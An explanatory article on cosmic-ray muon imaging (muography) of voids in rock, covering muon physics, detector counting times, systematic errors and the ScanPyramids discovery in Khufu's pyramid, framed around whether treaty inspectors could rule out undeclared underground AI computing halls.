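# Cosmic-ray muon imaging of hidden voids, and whether inspectors could use it to rule out undeclared underground halls

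## How cosmic-ray muons reveal a void in rock

Muon imaging, or muography, maps the inside of large solid objects by counting muons, charged particles that constantly fall on the Earth's surface. Some of them have enough energy to pass through hundreds of metres of rock. Because rock stops a share of the muons and an empty chamber or tunnel stops almost none, more muons reach a detector from the direction of a void than from the solid rock around it. Physicists have used this effect to find unknown spaces inside the Great Pyramid, to study volcanoes and mines, and to check how much fuel remained in the wrecked reactors at Fukushima.

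Inspectors might also use muon imaging to look for undeclared halls. If states agreed to limit AI, one of them could declare a computing site inside a mountain and secretly dig another hall beside or beneath it. Muon detectors are attractive for such a check because they need no artificial source of radiation, and no drilling if they stand in existing rooms. How useful they would be depends on where muons come from and how much rock they can cross.

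### From the upper atmosphere to the ground

A muon has the same electric charge as an electron and about 200 times the mass. It is unstable and lasts 2.2 millionths of a second on average, as Bilin and Akçit note in *Cosmic Rays as an Interdisciplinary Earth Observation Tool* (2026). Cosmic rays constantly replenish the supply. They are atomic nuclei, mostly single protons, that reach the Earth from space at almost the speed of light. When one strikes a nitrogen or oxygen nucleus in the atmosphere, typically about 15 km up, the collision produces a spray of short-lived particles, mainly pions and kaons. The charged pions nearly always decay into a muon and a neutrino.

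Many muons reach the ground because fast particles decay more slowly, as measured from the ground, than particles at rest. Without this relativistic effect, a muon travelling at close to the speed of light would cover only about 660 m in its average lifetime of 2.2 millionths of a second. *Atmospheric muons as an imaging tool* (Bonechi, D'Alessandro and Giammanco, 2019) estimates that a muon of 4 GeV can travel some 24 km before it decays. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is the usual unit for the energy of such particles; the mass of a proton corresponds to just under 1 GeV.) Muons are also unaffected by the strong nuclear force, and their greater mass spares them the radiation losses that quickly stop electrons. Most of the other particles in the spray are lost on the way down.

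About one muon per minute crosses each square centimetre of a horizontal surface at sea level, or about 10,000 per square metre, according to *Cosmic Rays* (Beatty, Matthews and Wakely, 2021), a chapter in the Particle Data Group's standard reference work for physicists. Bonechi and colleagues use a rounder figure that comes to 6,000 per square metre per minute. The difference matters little in practice, since a survey team normally measures the local rate with its own detector.

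Muons reach the ground with a mean energy of about 4 GeV, enough to penetrate only about 8 m of rock. Imaging a mountain therefore depends on the few muons with tens or hundreds of times that energy. The energy spectrum, the number of muons at each energy, drops steeply above about 10 GeV. Of the muons that come straight down, only about one in a thousand has more than 130 GeV.

### How much rock a muon can cross

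What stops a muon is the amount of matter on its path, and the name for that amount is opacity. Lesparre, Gibert and colleagues (2010), in *Geophysical muon imaging*, a study of what the method can achieve on volcanoes, define it as the integral of density along the muon's path:

X = ∫ ρ dl

Here ρ is the density at each point and dl is a short step along the path. With density in grams per cubic centimetre and length in centimetres, opacity is in grams per square centimetre. It equals the mass of a column one square centimetre in cross-section, drawn along the muon's track. Physicists compare sites using "standard rock", a notional material with a density of 2.65 grams per cubic centimetre. Fifty metres of it have an opacity of 2.65 × 5,000 = 13,250 g/cm². A void is detectable only through its lower opacity, since ten metres of air contribute a little over 1 g/cm², while ten metres of standard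 rock contribute 2,650 g/cm².

A muon loses energy as it goes, at a rate that Groom, Mokhov and Striganov (2001) express as

−dE/dX = a + bE

The term a is the loss to electrons. The passing muon's electric field knocks electrons out of atoms or lifts them to higher energy levels, and each encounter takes a little of the muon's energy. This loss hardly depends on the muon's energy. It is between 2 and 2.7 MeV (million electronvolts) for each g/cm² from 4 GeV to 1,000 GeV, which in standard rock means half a GeV or slightly more per metre. The term bE covers radiative losses, in which the muon creates an electron and a positron, breaks up a nucleus, or emits a photon as a nucleus deflects it. These losses grow in proportion to the muon's energy, so they are negligible for an average muon and large for a very energetic one. In standard rock the two terms are equal at 693 GeV, according to the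 Particle Data Group's *Muons in standard rock*.

The minimum energy for a given thickness follows directly. Treat a and b as constants, start the muon at the surface with energy E_min, and let it run out of energy just as it arrives at the detector. Integrating the law from one end of the path to the other gives

E_min = (a/b)(e^(bX) − 1)

When bX is small, this reduces to E_min ≈ aX, the loss per unit of matter times the amount of matter. For 50 m of standard rock, the opacity is 13,250 g/cm². Beatty and colleagues' value of a at 10 GeV (2.17 MeV per g/cm²) then gives 28.8 GeV, and radiation adds only 0.4 GeV. For 300 m, the opacity is 79,500 g/cm². With their values for 100 GeV (a = 2.44 MeV per g/cm², b = 3.04 × 10⁻⁶ per g/cm²), aX is 194 GeV, and including radiation raises the threshold to 220 GeV. Lesparre and colleagues, who let the loss rate vary with energy, put the two thresholds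 at about 30 GeV and 200 GeV.

The Particle Data Group's table also lets a and b vary. Converted to metres of standard rock, it gives these ranges:

| Muon energy at the surface | Distance before it stops | Share of its initial loss rate due to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GeV | 8 m | 0.2% |
| 10 GeV | 19 m | 1% |
| 30 GeV | 51 m | 3% |
| 100 GeV | 154 m | 11% |
| 200 GeV | 281 m | 21% |
| 1,000 GeV | 926 m | 59% |

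These are average ranges. Individual muons of the same energy stop somewhat sooner or later, because radiation takes their energy in irregular lumps.

Sources differ on how much the type of rock matters. Lesparre and colleagues hold that the standard-rock curves are safe for almost any common rock once the density is right, because the energy muons lose to electrons depends on the proportion of protons among the nuclear particles, which is close to one half in nearly all common rocks. Beatty and colleagues warn that the loss parameters are quite sensitive to composition and need a separate evaluation at each site. Both can be right at different depths, because the energy lost to radiation depends more strongly on which elements are present, and this loss is small under 50 m of rock but substantial under several hundred metres.

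### Why a void appears as an excess of muons

A detector cannot measure opacity directly. It counts muons, and the useful quantity is the survival rate: the count through rock divided by the open-sky count for the same direction and the same length of time. Qi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional density and air-rock interface reconstruction with muography*, write it as

S = (N_rock / t_rock) / (N_sky / t_sky)

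where N is the number of muons and t the time over which the detector collected them. Dividing one count by the other removes the detector's area and most of its imperfections, since they affect both counts alike. The analyst then works backwards. A known energy spectrum shows which minimum energy would let just that fraction through, and the range table turns the minimum energy into an opacity.

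For vertical muons above about 100 GeV, Beatty and colleagues supply an approximate spectrum. The number per square centimetre, second, steradian (a unit of solid angle) and GeV is

0.14 E^(−2.7) × [ 1/(1 + 1.1 E cos θ/115) + 0.054/(1 + 1.1 E cos θ/850) ]

with E in GeV and θ the angle from the vertical. The two fractions are the contributions of pions and kaons. This is enough for a small example.

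A muon coming from directly overhead needs about 134 GeV to reach a detector under 200 m of standard rock. If a hall replaces 10 m of that rock, the threshold drops to about 127 GeV. For every million muons that the detector would record from a small overhead patch of open sky, the formula gives about 1,010 through the solid rock and about 1,155 through the rock with the hall. The extra 145 muons started with between 127 and 134 GeV, enough to cross 190 m of rock but not 200 m. The hall reduces the opacity by 5% but raises the count by 14%, because the spectrum is so steep that a slightly lower threshold admits many more muons. Given enough counting time, that excess stands out from the neighbouring directions.

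Comparing muon survival in neighbouring directions is more dependable than using the absolute survival rate. Published muon spectra disagree, and Lesparre and colleagues point out that any error in the assumed incoming flux causes an error in the calculated density. The flux also changes with the seasons. When the stratosphere is warm and thin, pions travel further before they hit another nucleus, so more of them decay into muons first. Detectors deep underground have recorded seasonal swings of several per cent. Dividing by the open-sky count does not remove this effect, because that count is mostly low-energy muons, which barely respond to it. But the effect shifts the counts in nearby directions by nearly the same amount, so a void still appears as a local excess of muons.

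A bump in the muon count can have causes other than a void. The count depends on total opacity, and 190 m of rock plus a 10 m hall has the same total opacity as 200 m of rock that is 5% less dense throughout. A bed of porous rock, or a dip in the ground surface that the map does not show, can therefore look like a void. Counts from a single detector position also don't show how far along the line of sight the missing matter lies. Counts from several positions and a good survey of the terrain help with both problems.

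Opacity combines density and length, so an investigator who knows one can solve for the other. The first practical use of the method solved for length. *The MIMA project* (2018), a paper on a portable muon detector, recounts that in 1955 the British physicist E. P. George published a measurement of the overburden, the rock between a detector and the open sky, above a tunnel inside a mountain. The tunnel was in Australia, in the Snowy Mountains hydroelectric scheme, and the result agreed with rock cores from drilling. According to Bonechi and colleagues, George's Geiger counters did not register the direction of each muon, but George could move them along the tunnel and compare the rates. The rates were enough to measure depth but not to form an image, which required detectors that recorded tracks. Luis Alvarez's team took such detectors into Khafre's pyramid in the following decade.

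Imaging also requires muons to travel in nearly straight lines. The electric fields of nuclei deflect them only slightly, mostly near the end of their path, where they have slowed down. Lesparre and colleagues calculate a typical total deflection of about 20 milliradians after 50 m of standard rock and 12 milliradians after 300 m. The deflection is smaller in thicker rock because only the more energetic muons get through. When a muon's path is traced back over 50 m, a deflection of 20 milliradians misplaces a feature by about a metre, which is tolerable in a search for a large hall.

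That deflection is a nuisance in transmission muography, the method described so far, but scattering tomography uses it. Detectors on both sides of an object record each muon's direction before and after it passes through, and the size of the change indicates the material in between. A 3 GeV muon crossing 10 cm of material typically turns by 2.3 milliradians in water, 11 in iron and 20 in lead, according to figures Bonechi and colleagues cite. The method therefore suits dense metals such as nuclear fuel, in objects small enough to fit between two detectors. Searching for a hall inside a mountain requires transmission muography, because a mountain is too big to fit between detectors and the muons that cross it lose so much energy that their final deflection reflects mostly the last few metres of rock.

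### Muons away from the vertical

More muons come from overhead than from the side, because a slanting muon crosses more air, losing more energy and having more time to decay. Beatty and colleagues give the overall rate at the ground as proportional to cos² θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. The rate at 60 degrees is therefore a quarter of the overhead rate, and at 75 degrees about a fifteenth.

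That rule describes muons of around 3 GeV, but the ones that penetrate deep rock behave differently. A pion on a slanting path spends longer in the thin upper air, where it meets few nuclei, so it is more likely to decay into a muon before colliding. This matters most at high energies, where pions usually collide first. Away from the vertical there are therefore fewer muons in total, but a larger share of them are energetic. At very high energies, the rate rises with angle up to about 70 degrees, roughly as 1/cos θ.

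For 300 m of rock along the line of sight, the formula above gives about one and a half times as many muons from 60 degrees as from straight overhead. This comparison assumes equal rock in both directions, but under level ground a slanting line passes through more. With 150 m of overburden, a muon at 60 degrees crosses 300 m of rock and a vertical one crosses 150 m, so about a quarter as many muons arrive from 60 degrees as from overhead.

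Fewer muons arrive from near the horizon. Bonechi and colleagues cite one detector that, when turned from vertical to horizontal, received about one-eighth of the flux and so needed about eight times the exposure. The energy spectrum is also less certain near the horizon. At 85 degrees from vertical, the models that Lesparre and colleagues compared differed by a factor of two at low energies.

### Muons come only from the sky

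No usable muons come up through the ground. Even a muon with 100,000 GeV, about 25,000 times the average, stops within about 4.5 km of standard rock, and the Earth is more than 12,000 km across. Neutrinos do pass through the planet, and occasionally one strikes a nucleus and produces a muon that travels upwards. At the rates Beatty and colleagues list, a detector of one square metre with a one-steradian view would record about one such muon every 15 years.

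So a detector images only what is higher than it, either overhead or off to the side. On the floor of a declared hall, it can test the rock over the roof, but it gives no information about a second hall under the floor, even with a longer count or a larger detector. Testing for that second hall requires a detector placed deeper than it.

A detector beside a void, at the same level, has to rely on muons that arrive near the horizon, and these have crossed much more rock. Suppose an undeclared hall with a roof 10 m high lies 50 m to one side of the detector. From the detector, it fills only the lowest 11 degrees above the horizon. If the overburden is 100 m thick and the ground above is level, a muon arriving at 11 degrees has passed through about 500 m of rock and must have started with more than 400 GeV, compared with about 62 GeV for one from straight overhead. At lower angles the path is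 even longer. A steep hillside helps because it shortens the path through rock at low angles. A tunnel that allows the detector to be placed further below the suspected hall also helps.

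## How long a detector must count

Muons arrive at random, so a detector rarely counts the same number from two directions, even when both pass through the same amount of rock. If it records 103 muons from one direction and 97 from the other, chance can easily explain the difference. An excess is evidence of a void only when it is clearly larger than chance variation. Lesparre and colleagues derived a condition that a survey team can use to estimate in advance how long the detector must count to reveal such an excess.

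### Acceptance

The number of muons that a telescope can expect to record is

N = t × A × I

Here t is the counting time in days, and I is the flux of muons that pass through the rock, in muons per cm² per sr per day. A is the acceptance, the telescope's collecting area multiplied by the solid angle it views, in cm² sr.

In one telescope that Lesparre and colleagues describe, two square panels face each other 80 cm apart. Each panel is a grid of 16 by 16 pixels, each 5 cm wide. A muon that crosses both panels triggers one pixel in each, and the sideways offset between the two pixels gives its direction, which can be any of 961. The acceptance is greatest straight ahead, where every pixel has another directly opposite, and reaches about 25 cm² sr for that one direction. Few pairs of pixels line up towards the edges of the view, and the acceptance there falls almost to zero. The telescope nominally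 covers 30 degrees to either side of its axis, but only the inner 15 degrees or so are of much use.

An analyst can also add together the counts from neighbouring directions. The combined patch has a larger acceptance, so its count builds up faster, but details smaller than the patch disappear.

### The feasibility condition

When the expected count is N, chance typically moves the actual count up or down by √N, which is one standard deviation, or one sigma. For 100 muons, one sigma is 10, or 10% of the count, while for 10,000 muons it is 100, or 1%.

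Suppose that a void raises the flux from I to I + ΔI. In time t the telescope records t A ΔI extra muons. For the excess to exceed one sigma,

t A ΔI > √(t A I)

Squaring both sides and dividing by t A I gives the condition of Lesparre and colleagues:

t A (ΔI)² / I > 1

A two-sigma excess requires 4 on the right-hand side, and a five-sigma excess requires 25. Doubling the acceptance halves the time. A void that produces half the extra flux takes four times as long to detect.

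A one-sigma excess is weak evidence of a void, because chance alone produces an excess at least that large about one time in six. In a telescope with 961 directions, about 150 would show such an excess even if there were no void, and about 20 would show an excess of at least two sigma. A search over many directions therefore needs a threshold of around five sigma, which chance exceeds only about once in 3.5 million trials.

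Lesparre and colleagues applied the condition to two underground laboratories. One, at Mont Terri in Switzerland, lies under 250 to 500 m of clay and limestone. The layers hardly change along one horizontal direction, so the team could merge pixels in groups of seven and raise the acceptance to about 100 cm² sr. They calculated that the telescope would need 90 to 96 days, depending on the model of the incoming flux, to detect a 10 m shift in the boundary between clay and limestone at one sigma, within a total of 300 m of rock. Detecting the same shift at five sigma would take more than six years.

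The Roselend laboratory in the French Alps has only 10 to 50 m of rock above it, and the flux is far higher, between 13 and 185 muons per cm² sr day. A detector with an acceptance of 20 cm² sr would take 13.5 days under the thinnest rock and 72 days under the thickest to detect a density change of 0.01 g/cm³, again at one sigma.

These times are long because the density differences being measured are small. A hall is a much easier target, since rock and air differ by about 2.65 g/cm³, whereas the clay and limestone at Mont Terri differ by 0.3 g/cm³. At Roselend, a density drop of 0.01 g/cm³ throughout 50 m of rock removes as much mass from a muon's path as an air gap less than 20 cm high.

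### A hall above the detector

Suppose an undeclared hall 10 m high, 20 m wide and 30 m long is centred above a horizontal detector of one square metre, with its floor 40 m above the detector. Muons that cross the hall's full height enter through its roof, which is 50 m above the detector and covers about 0.23 steradians as seen from there. After a small reduction for muons that meet the detector at an angle, the acceptance for the whole hall is about 2,200 cm² sr.

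The flux at each depth follows from an empirical formula by the physicist S. Miyake, which Cao and Koltick (2024), in *Cosmic Ray Induced Neutron Production in a Lead Target*, compared with measurements in a Finnish mine:

I ∝ (X + 10)^(−1.53) × e^(−0.0008X) / (X + 400)

X is the depth in metres of water equivalent, the thickness of water that would have the same opacity. One metre of standard rock equals 2.65 m of water. Cao and Koltick fitted the constant in front of the formula to the total flux from all directions, so it is unsuitable for the vertical flux. This calculation therefore uses only the shape of their curve and scales it to match the 13 muons per cm² sr day that Lesparre and colleagues give for 50 m of rock at Roselend.

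An independent calculation supports the result. Kudryavtsev (2008), in *Muon simulation codes MUSIC and MUSUN for underground physics*, simulated individual muons passing through standard rock. Converted to the same units, the simulated vertical flux is 0.92 at 189 m and 0.13 at 377 m, compared with 0.84 and 0.13 from the scaled curve.

| Standard rock above the detector | Vertical flux (per cm² sr day) | Extra muons due to the hall | Muons per day from the hall's directions if the rock is solid (1 m² detector) | Time to five sigma, 1 m² detector | Time to five sigma, 30 × 30 cm detector |
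|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 9.7 | 39% | 21,000 | 11 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 m | 3.5 | 24% | 7,800 | 1.3 hours | 15 hours |
| 200 m | 0.73 | 14% | 1,600 | 20 hours | 9 days |
| 300 m | 0.25 | 10% | 550 | 4.6 days | 51 days |

The thickness in the first column includes the 10 m that the hall replaces. The last row shows where the times come from. In 4.6 days, the larger detector would record about 2,500 muons from the directions of the hall if the rock were solid. One sigma is √2,500, or 50, and the hall would add about 250 muons, or five sigma.

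A detector must count more than eighty times as long at a depth of 300 m as at 100 m, for two reasons. The muon flux is 14 times lower, and the hall makes up a smaller share of the rock on each path. The excess of muons is therefore a smaller percentage, and the detector needs about six times as many muons to establish it.

The times are somewhat too short, because they are calculated as if every path were vertical, which overstates the counts by a few per cent, and as if the detector missed no muons. The calculation also assumes that the analyst already knows what count to expect through solid rock. If that figure comes from a neighbouring patch of equal size, both counts vary by chance and the times roughly double. Even so, a square metre of detector directly below a hall of this size would need to count for days under 300 m of rock, and only hours under 100 m.

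### Why surveys take weeks or months

Real surveys usually take much longer than the table suggests, partly because the table treats the whole hall as a single patch. A team that does not know where a hall might be, or wants to see its outline, has to divide the detector's view into smaller patches. If the hall's directions are split into 20 equal parts, each part has a twentieth of the acceptance, and the one-square-metre detector under 300 m of rock would need about three months to reach five sigma in each.

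Most field telescopes are smaller than a square metre. The telescope with an acceptance of 25 cm² sr in its best direction would need about five days to detect a 10 m void under 100 m of rock at five sigma, and more than a year under 300 m. Lesparre and colleagues planned a larger version with up to 250 cm² sr per direction, which they thought was probably the largest instrument a helicopter could deliver to rough ground. A site with roads and wide tunnels would allow a larger detector, but it would still have to fit in the space where it is used.

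Halls are rarely straight overhead. In *Cosmic muon flux at shallow depths underground*, Bogdanova, Gavrilov and colleagues calculated how the flux varies with direction under level ground. Down to 100 m of standard rock, it stays close to the cos² θ rule that applies at the surface, so about half as many muons arrive from 45 degrees as from overhead. If the hall in the example moved 50 m sideways, its roof would also appear about a third as large from the detector. Even a detector tilted to face the hall would receive only about a sixth as many muons from that direction. The percentage excess would hardly change, because the muons' paths through the rock and through the hall would both be about 40% longer. Under 100 m of rock, the count would take roughly five times as long. Stray particles that never crossed the rock are a further problem for telescopes pointed almost horizontally.

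Finally, a team with a single telescope must repeat the exposure at several positions to find out how far away a void lies.

Better analysis can shorten the counting time somewhat. Benton, Mitchell and colleagues (2020) studied cases in which the muon count changes by only about 1%, too little to form a recognisable image, in *Optimizing geophysical muon radiography using information theory*. Their method starts from a model of the geology with a few unknown quantities, such as the extent of a plume of carbon dioxide injected underground. It combines the counts from all directions, giving most weight to the directions in which those quantities affect the count most. In a simulated case, the method could roughly double the effective sensitivity of the detectors. An inspector with a particular hall in mind could use the same approach, but searching for a hall of unknown size and position would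 mean testing many such models.

Benton and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much an analyst could learn from the counts by any method. For a single direction and a single unknown, the limit is proportional to the count rate times the square of the fractional change, which is A(ΔI)²/I, the same quantity as in the feasibility condition. So an analyst can make better use of the muons, but a small detector will still need a long time to detect a weak signal.

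### Errors that longer counting does not remove

The feasibility condition accounts only for chance variation in the count. It assumes that the expected count through solid rock is exactly right. Benton and colleagues make nearly the same assumption when they require errors in the expected rates to be much smaller than the signal. The expected count depends on the density of the rock, the shape of the ground, the incoming flux and the performance of the detector. An error in any of these changes the expected count by the same percentage however long the detector runs.

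Let f be the fraction by which the hall raises the count, and s the fractional uncertainty in the expected count. The size of the excess, in sigmas, is then

fN / √(N + s²N²)

As the muon count N grows, the significance levels off at f/s. Under 300 m of rock, f is about 10%. The one-square-metre detector would reach five sigma in 4.6 days if the uncertainty s were zero. It takes about 6 days if s is 1% and about 11 days if s is 1.5%. If s is 2%, it never reaches five sigma.

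A 10 m void in 300 m of rock lowers the opacity by 3.3%. A 3.3% error in the assumed density can look the same, for example if the rock has a density of 2.56 g/cm³ instead of 2.65. For a five-sigma detection, the density error can be only about a fifth of that, or 0.7%. The allowable error is larger closer to the surface, at about 1% under 200 m of rock, 2% under 100 m and just over 3% under 60 m.

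Rock density varies by more than this. *Monte Carlo Characterization of the Cosmic Ray Muon Flux* (Gadey, Chatzidakis and Farsoni, 2019) lists average densities for planned and existing underground nuclear waste repositories, ranging from 1.87 g/cm³ for clay and shale at a US site to 2.75 g/cm³ for granite in Finland. Even the Finnish and Swedish granites differ by almost 2%, which is equivalent to more than 5 m of rock in 300 m.

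Comparing neighbouring directions does not distinguish a possible hall from a local change in the rock that lies in the same directions. At the densities of Mont Terri, 90 m of clay where limestone was expected would reduce the mass along a path about as much as a 10 m hall would. Rock cores reduce the uncertainty where holes have been drilled. Measuring from several positions also helps, because a geological layer usually extends much further than a hall.

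Inspectors could also compare measurements taken in the same directions at different times. The density of undisturbed rock then cancels out, and any rock removed between the measurements shows up as a difference. Gadey and colleagues considered using muon monitoring this way to detect unauthorised digging at waste repositories. However, a hall that was already there at the first measurement also cancels out.

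To calculate the expected count from theory, an inspector needs to know how many muons reach the surface at each energy. Bogdanova and colleagues estimate that existing measurements are accurate to 7% at 10 GeV and 17% at 1,000 GeV. Experiments in this range disagree so widely that Bugaev, Misaki and colleagues (1998), in *Atmospheric Muon Flux at Sea Level, Underground, and Underwater*, inferred systematic errors of up to 30–35% in some of them. Under 300 m of rock, a 10% error is as large as the hall's entire effect on the count.

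Underground measurements narrow the range. *Calculation of the Underground Muon Intensity Crouch Curve* (Reichenbacher and de Jong, 2007) used the approximate spectrum from the earlier 200 m example to predict the flux at depths beyond about 380 m of standard rock, then adjusted the spectrum to match a worldwide average of measurements there. The best fit multiplied the formula by 0.805 and changed the exponent from −2.7 to −2.643, which brought the predictions within 6% of the measurements. At 220 GeV, the threshold for 300 m of rock, those adjustments together raise the flux by about 9%. The choice between two reasonable versions of the formula can therefore change the predicted flux almost as much as a hall would.

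Computer simulation starts from the same uncertain surface flux and can add its own errors. Gadey and colleagues simulated the flux under 500 m of standard rock. Their result was almost 700% too high when they included muon energies up to 60,000 GeV, but within about 15% of measurements when they stopped at 20,000 GeV. Muons above 20,000 GeV are far too rare to explain the difference, so it probably came from how the program generated them.

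Calibrating at the site is safer. Cao and Koltick did this for Finland's Pyhäsalmi mine by fitting the scale of Miyake's formula to fluxes that others had measured there. Their simulation differed from the fitted curve by 5.8% on average. An inspector could do the same in a part of the site where drilling has confirmed solid rock.

Lesparre and colleagues recommend taking an open-sky measurement at the site before pointing the telescope at its target. The team can use it to check how much the telescope's real acceptance differs from the calculated one and to rescale the flux model to local conditions such as altitude. Going from sea level to 1,000 m raises the flux by about 5% for 20 GeV muons and 3% for 40 GeV muons.

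For a detector in a tunnel, however, an open-sky measurement requires carrying the instrument outside and back. The two counts come from different days, and the flux may have changed in between.

An experiment beneath a water tower near Lyon, published in 2016, shows how large such changes can be. French physicists placed a telescope under the tank in November 2014 and combined the counts from all its viewing directions, which gave an acceptance of 630 cm² sr. For three weeks the water stayed about 5 m deep, yet the muon count drifted by up to 3%. The drift followed the weather, with a 10 hPa rise in air pressure, about 1% of normal pressure, lowering the count by 1.2%. Over the next six weeks the water level varied, and the count rose by as much as 15% when the level dropped by nearly 2 m. Correcting for pressure reduced the scatter in the hourly counts from 1.9% to 1.1%.

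Under 300 m of rock, the direct effect of air pressure is negligible, since a rise of 10 hPa adds only about 10 g/cm² to an opacity of 79,500 g/cm². But pressure does affect the low-energy muons that dominate the open-sky count, so an inspector who divides by a sky count taken on a day of unusual pressure introduces an error into the result. According to Lesparre and colleagues, solar activity also makes the flux uncertain, by about 10% at 1 GeV, 1% at 10 GeV and less at higher energies.

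In November 2026 an international group including the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) announced a way to correct for this drift as it happens. The group ran two telescopes simultaneously, one facing the target and the other the sky, according to AIST's *宇宙線で物体内部を見るミュオグラフィの精度を向上* (roughly, "Improving the accuracy of muography"). Any change that affects both count rates equally cancels out in their ratio. The usual method, which takes the two measurements at different times, had given a relative error of about 20%. The new method greatly reduced the error and gave a result consistent with the reference density.

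The correction works less well for deep sites, because a warm stratosphere raises the count deep underground but not the open-sky count. The open-sky count might even fall slightly, because warm air expands, so muons form higher up and more of the slow ones decay before they reach the ground. By a formula that Lesparre and colleagues quote, a warming of 5 K, from about 220 K, would raise the count under 300 m of rock by about 1.7%. An error of that size is close to the 2% at which a five-sigma detection of the hall becomes impossible. Comparing neighbouring directions avoids the problem, but comparing two dates would require a reference telescope under a similar thickness of rock already known to be solid.

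## The Great Pyramid: a large void and a corridor

The Great Pyramid of Giza, which the pharaoh Khufu built as a tomb about 4,500 years ago, is an easier target for muon imaging than a mountain. Surveyors have measured its outer shape closely, most of its stone is limestone, and a team can carry detectors into rooms deep inside. The team can also use those rooms to test the detectors, because a working detector should record extra muons from the direction of any known room above it. Inspectors could run the same test at a declared site by checking that the declared halls appear where the plans show them.

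The pyramid is 139 m high and 230 m wide. It has one known chamber in the bedrock underneath and two in the masonry, the Queen's chamber and the King's chamber, which are about 20 m and 40 m above the ground. A steep passage, the Grand Gallery, climbs towards the King's chamber. The gallery is 47 m long and 8.6 m high but only 1 to 2 m wide.

In 2015 Cairo University's engineering faculty and the HIP Institute, a French non-profit organisation, started ScanPyramids, a project to look for unknown spaces in Egypt's pyramids without drilling. Half a century earlier, Alvarez had searched the neighbouring pyramid of Khafre and found no void. For ScanPyramids, three groups of physicists, from Nagoya University, KEK (Japan's national laboratory for accelerator physics) and CEA (France's atomic energy commission), each used a different type of detector. In November 2017 they announced a void at least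 30 m long above the Grand Gallery, in *Discovery of a big void in Khufu's Pyramid by observation of cosmic-ray muons* (Morishima and colleagues, 2017).

### Three detectors and what they need from a site

Nagoya's detector was nuclear emulsion film, a kind of photographic film. It is a plastic sheet coated on both sides with gelatine full of tiny silver bromide crystals. A muon that crosses the film alters the crystals in its path, and developing the film turns each altered crystal into a speck of silver. An automated microscope locates the resulting row of specks to less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and the slope of the row gives the direction the muon came from.

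Film needs no electricity and very little space, so the Nagoya group could lay it in the Queen's chamber and in a cramped tunnel dug long ago from a niche in the chamber's wall. But film does not record when a muon arrived. It accumulates the tracks of all charged particles from the day it is made, and eventually they become too crowded for the microscope to tell apart. The group therefore replaced the films about every two months, developed them in a darkroom in Egypt and took them to Nagoya for scanning. Nobody could see the results during an exposure, or correct them afterwards for a change in the weather on a particular day.

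KEK used bars of scintillator, a plastic that flashes faintly when a charged particle crosses it, with a light sensor on each bar to register the flash. Two layers of bars, laid crosswise, show the point where a muon crossed them. Another pair of layers higher up shows a second point, and the two points give the muon's direction. KEK's detector was 1.2 m square, about three times the area of film at one position, and it delivered data as it ran. It also needed a continuous 300 W power supply deep inside the pyramid.

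CEA's telescopes contained panels 50 cm square, filled with an argon-based gas. A muon knocks electrons out of the gas atoms, and a strong electric field next to a fine metal mesh multiplies those electrons into a pulse large enough to measure. CEA had tested this type of telescope on a water tower near Paris. At Giza it placed the telescopes outdoors, in front of the pyramid's north face, where they had to withstand desert heat. Each telescope used 35 W, about as much as a laptop, and sent its data to France over the mobile phone network.

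| | Nagoya University | KEK | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Emulsion film | Scintillator bars | Gas telescopes |
| Position | Queen's chamber and the tunnel beside it | Queen's chamber | Outside the north face |
| Size | 0.45 m² of film per position | 1.2 m square | 50 cm square |
| Power | None | 300 W | 35 W per telescope |
| When results arrive | After development and scanning | During the exposure | During the exposure, by mobile network |
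| Significance of the large void | Above 10 sigma | Above 10 sigma | 5.8 sigma |

### An excess above the Grand Gallery

Muons must cross 65 to 115 m of stone to reach the Queen's chamber, depending on their direction, and about 1% survive. In the chamber, 0.45 m² of film recorded 4.4 million tracks in 98 days, and in the tunnel the same area recorded 6.2 million in 140 days. Both totals work out at about 10 tracks per square centimetre per day, compared with roughly 1,440 muons in the open air, which is consistent with the 1% survival rate.

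The Nagoya group compared the number of tracks from each direction with a simulation of the pyramid that contained only the known rooms. The King's chamber and the Grand Gallery appeared where expected. The group also found a strip of extra muons, almost parallel to the gallery, that the simulation did not predict. The excess was more than 10 sigma, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

A void of this size should be easy to detect. Suppose it is 30 m long, 8 m high and 2 m wide, and lies 45 m above a film. It then covers about 0.03 steradians, so 0.45 m² of film has an acceptance of about 130 cm² sr for the whole void. The previous section gave a flux of 3.5 muons per cm² sr day under 100 m of standard rock. At that rate, the film would record about 46,000 muons from the direction of the void in 98 days if the stone were solid. Replacing 8 m of stone with air adds about 19%, or 8,700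 muons, which is about 40 times the chance variation of about 210. This ratio is lower for any one part of the void's image.

Because so many muons were recorded, errors in the simulated pyramid are a larger source of uncertainty than random variation in the count. But a wrong overall density for the stone would change the predicted count in every direction, and the excess was confined to a narrow strip. A local flaw in the masonry would have to run for 30 m in a straight line beside the gallery to produce the same pattern.

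### Locating the void from two positions

One set of films showed the direction of the void but not its distance. The group found the distance using the second set, about 10 m from the first. A nearby object shifts more than a distant one when an observer moves sideways, so the size of the shift gives the distance.

In the simplest geometry, the gallery and the void lie in the same vertical plane, with one film 5 m west of it and the other 5 m east. A part of the gallery 25 m above the films would then appear to shift by 23 degrees from one film to the other, while a void 45 m above them would shift by only 13 degrees. Morishima and colleagues placed the void 40 to 50 m from the films, well above the gallery, and estimated that it was at least 30 m long.

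In this simplified layout, the shift is 14 degrees for a void at 40 m and 11 degrees for one at 50 m, so an error of one degree changes the estimated distance by about 4 m. A longer baseline would have helped, but there were few places inside the pyramid to put the films.

A known room can hide an unknown one from a muon detector. KEK first placed its detector almost directly below the gallery, so the void lay behind the gallery and the extra muons from both arrived from the same directions. An analyst could mistake the void for a gallery slightly larger than the plans show, or for less dense stone around it. When KEK moved the detector to another part of the chamber, the two no longer overlapped, and the void appeared as a separate excess of muons, again above 10 sigma. For the same reason, inspectors using a single detector position might miss an undeclared hall directly above a declared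 one.

CEA's telescopes tested the result from outside. The gallery and the void both run roughly north to south, so they appear nearly end-on from the north face. A muon that travels along a void 30 m long avoids much more stone than one that crosses it from roof to floor. But far fewer such muons reach the telescope. A line that rises at 30 degrees from the foot of the north face passes through about 180 m of pyramid, and a void with the cross-section of the gallery, seen end-on from there, would cover less than a thousandth of a steradian, compared with about 0.03 from the Queen's chamber.

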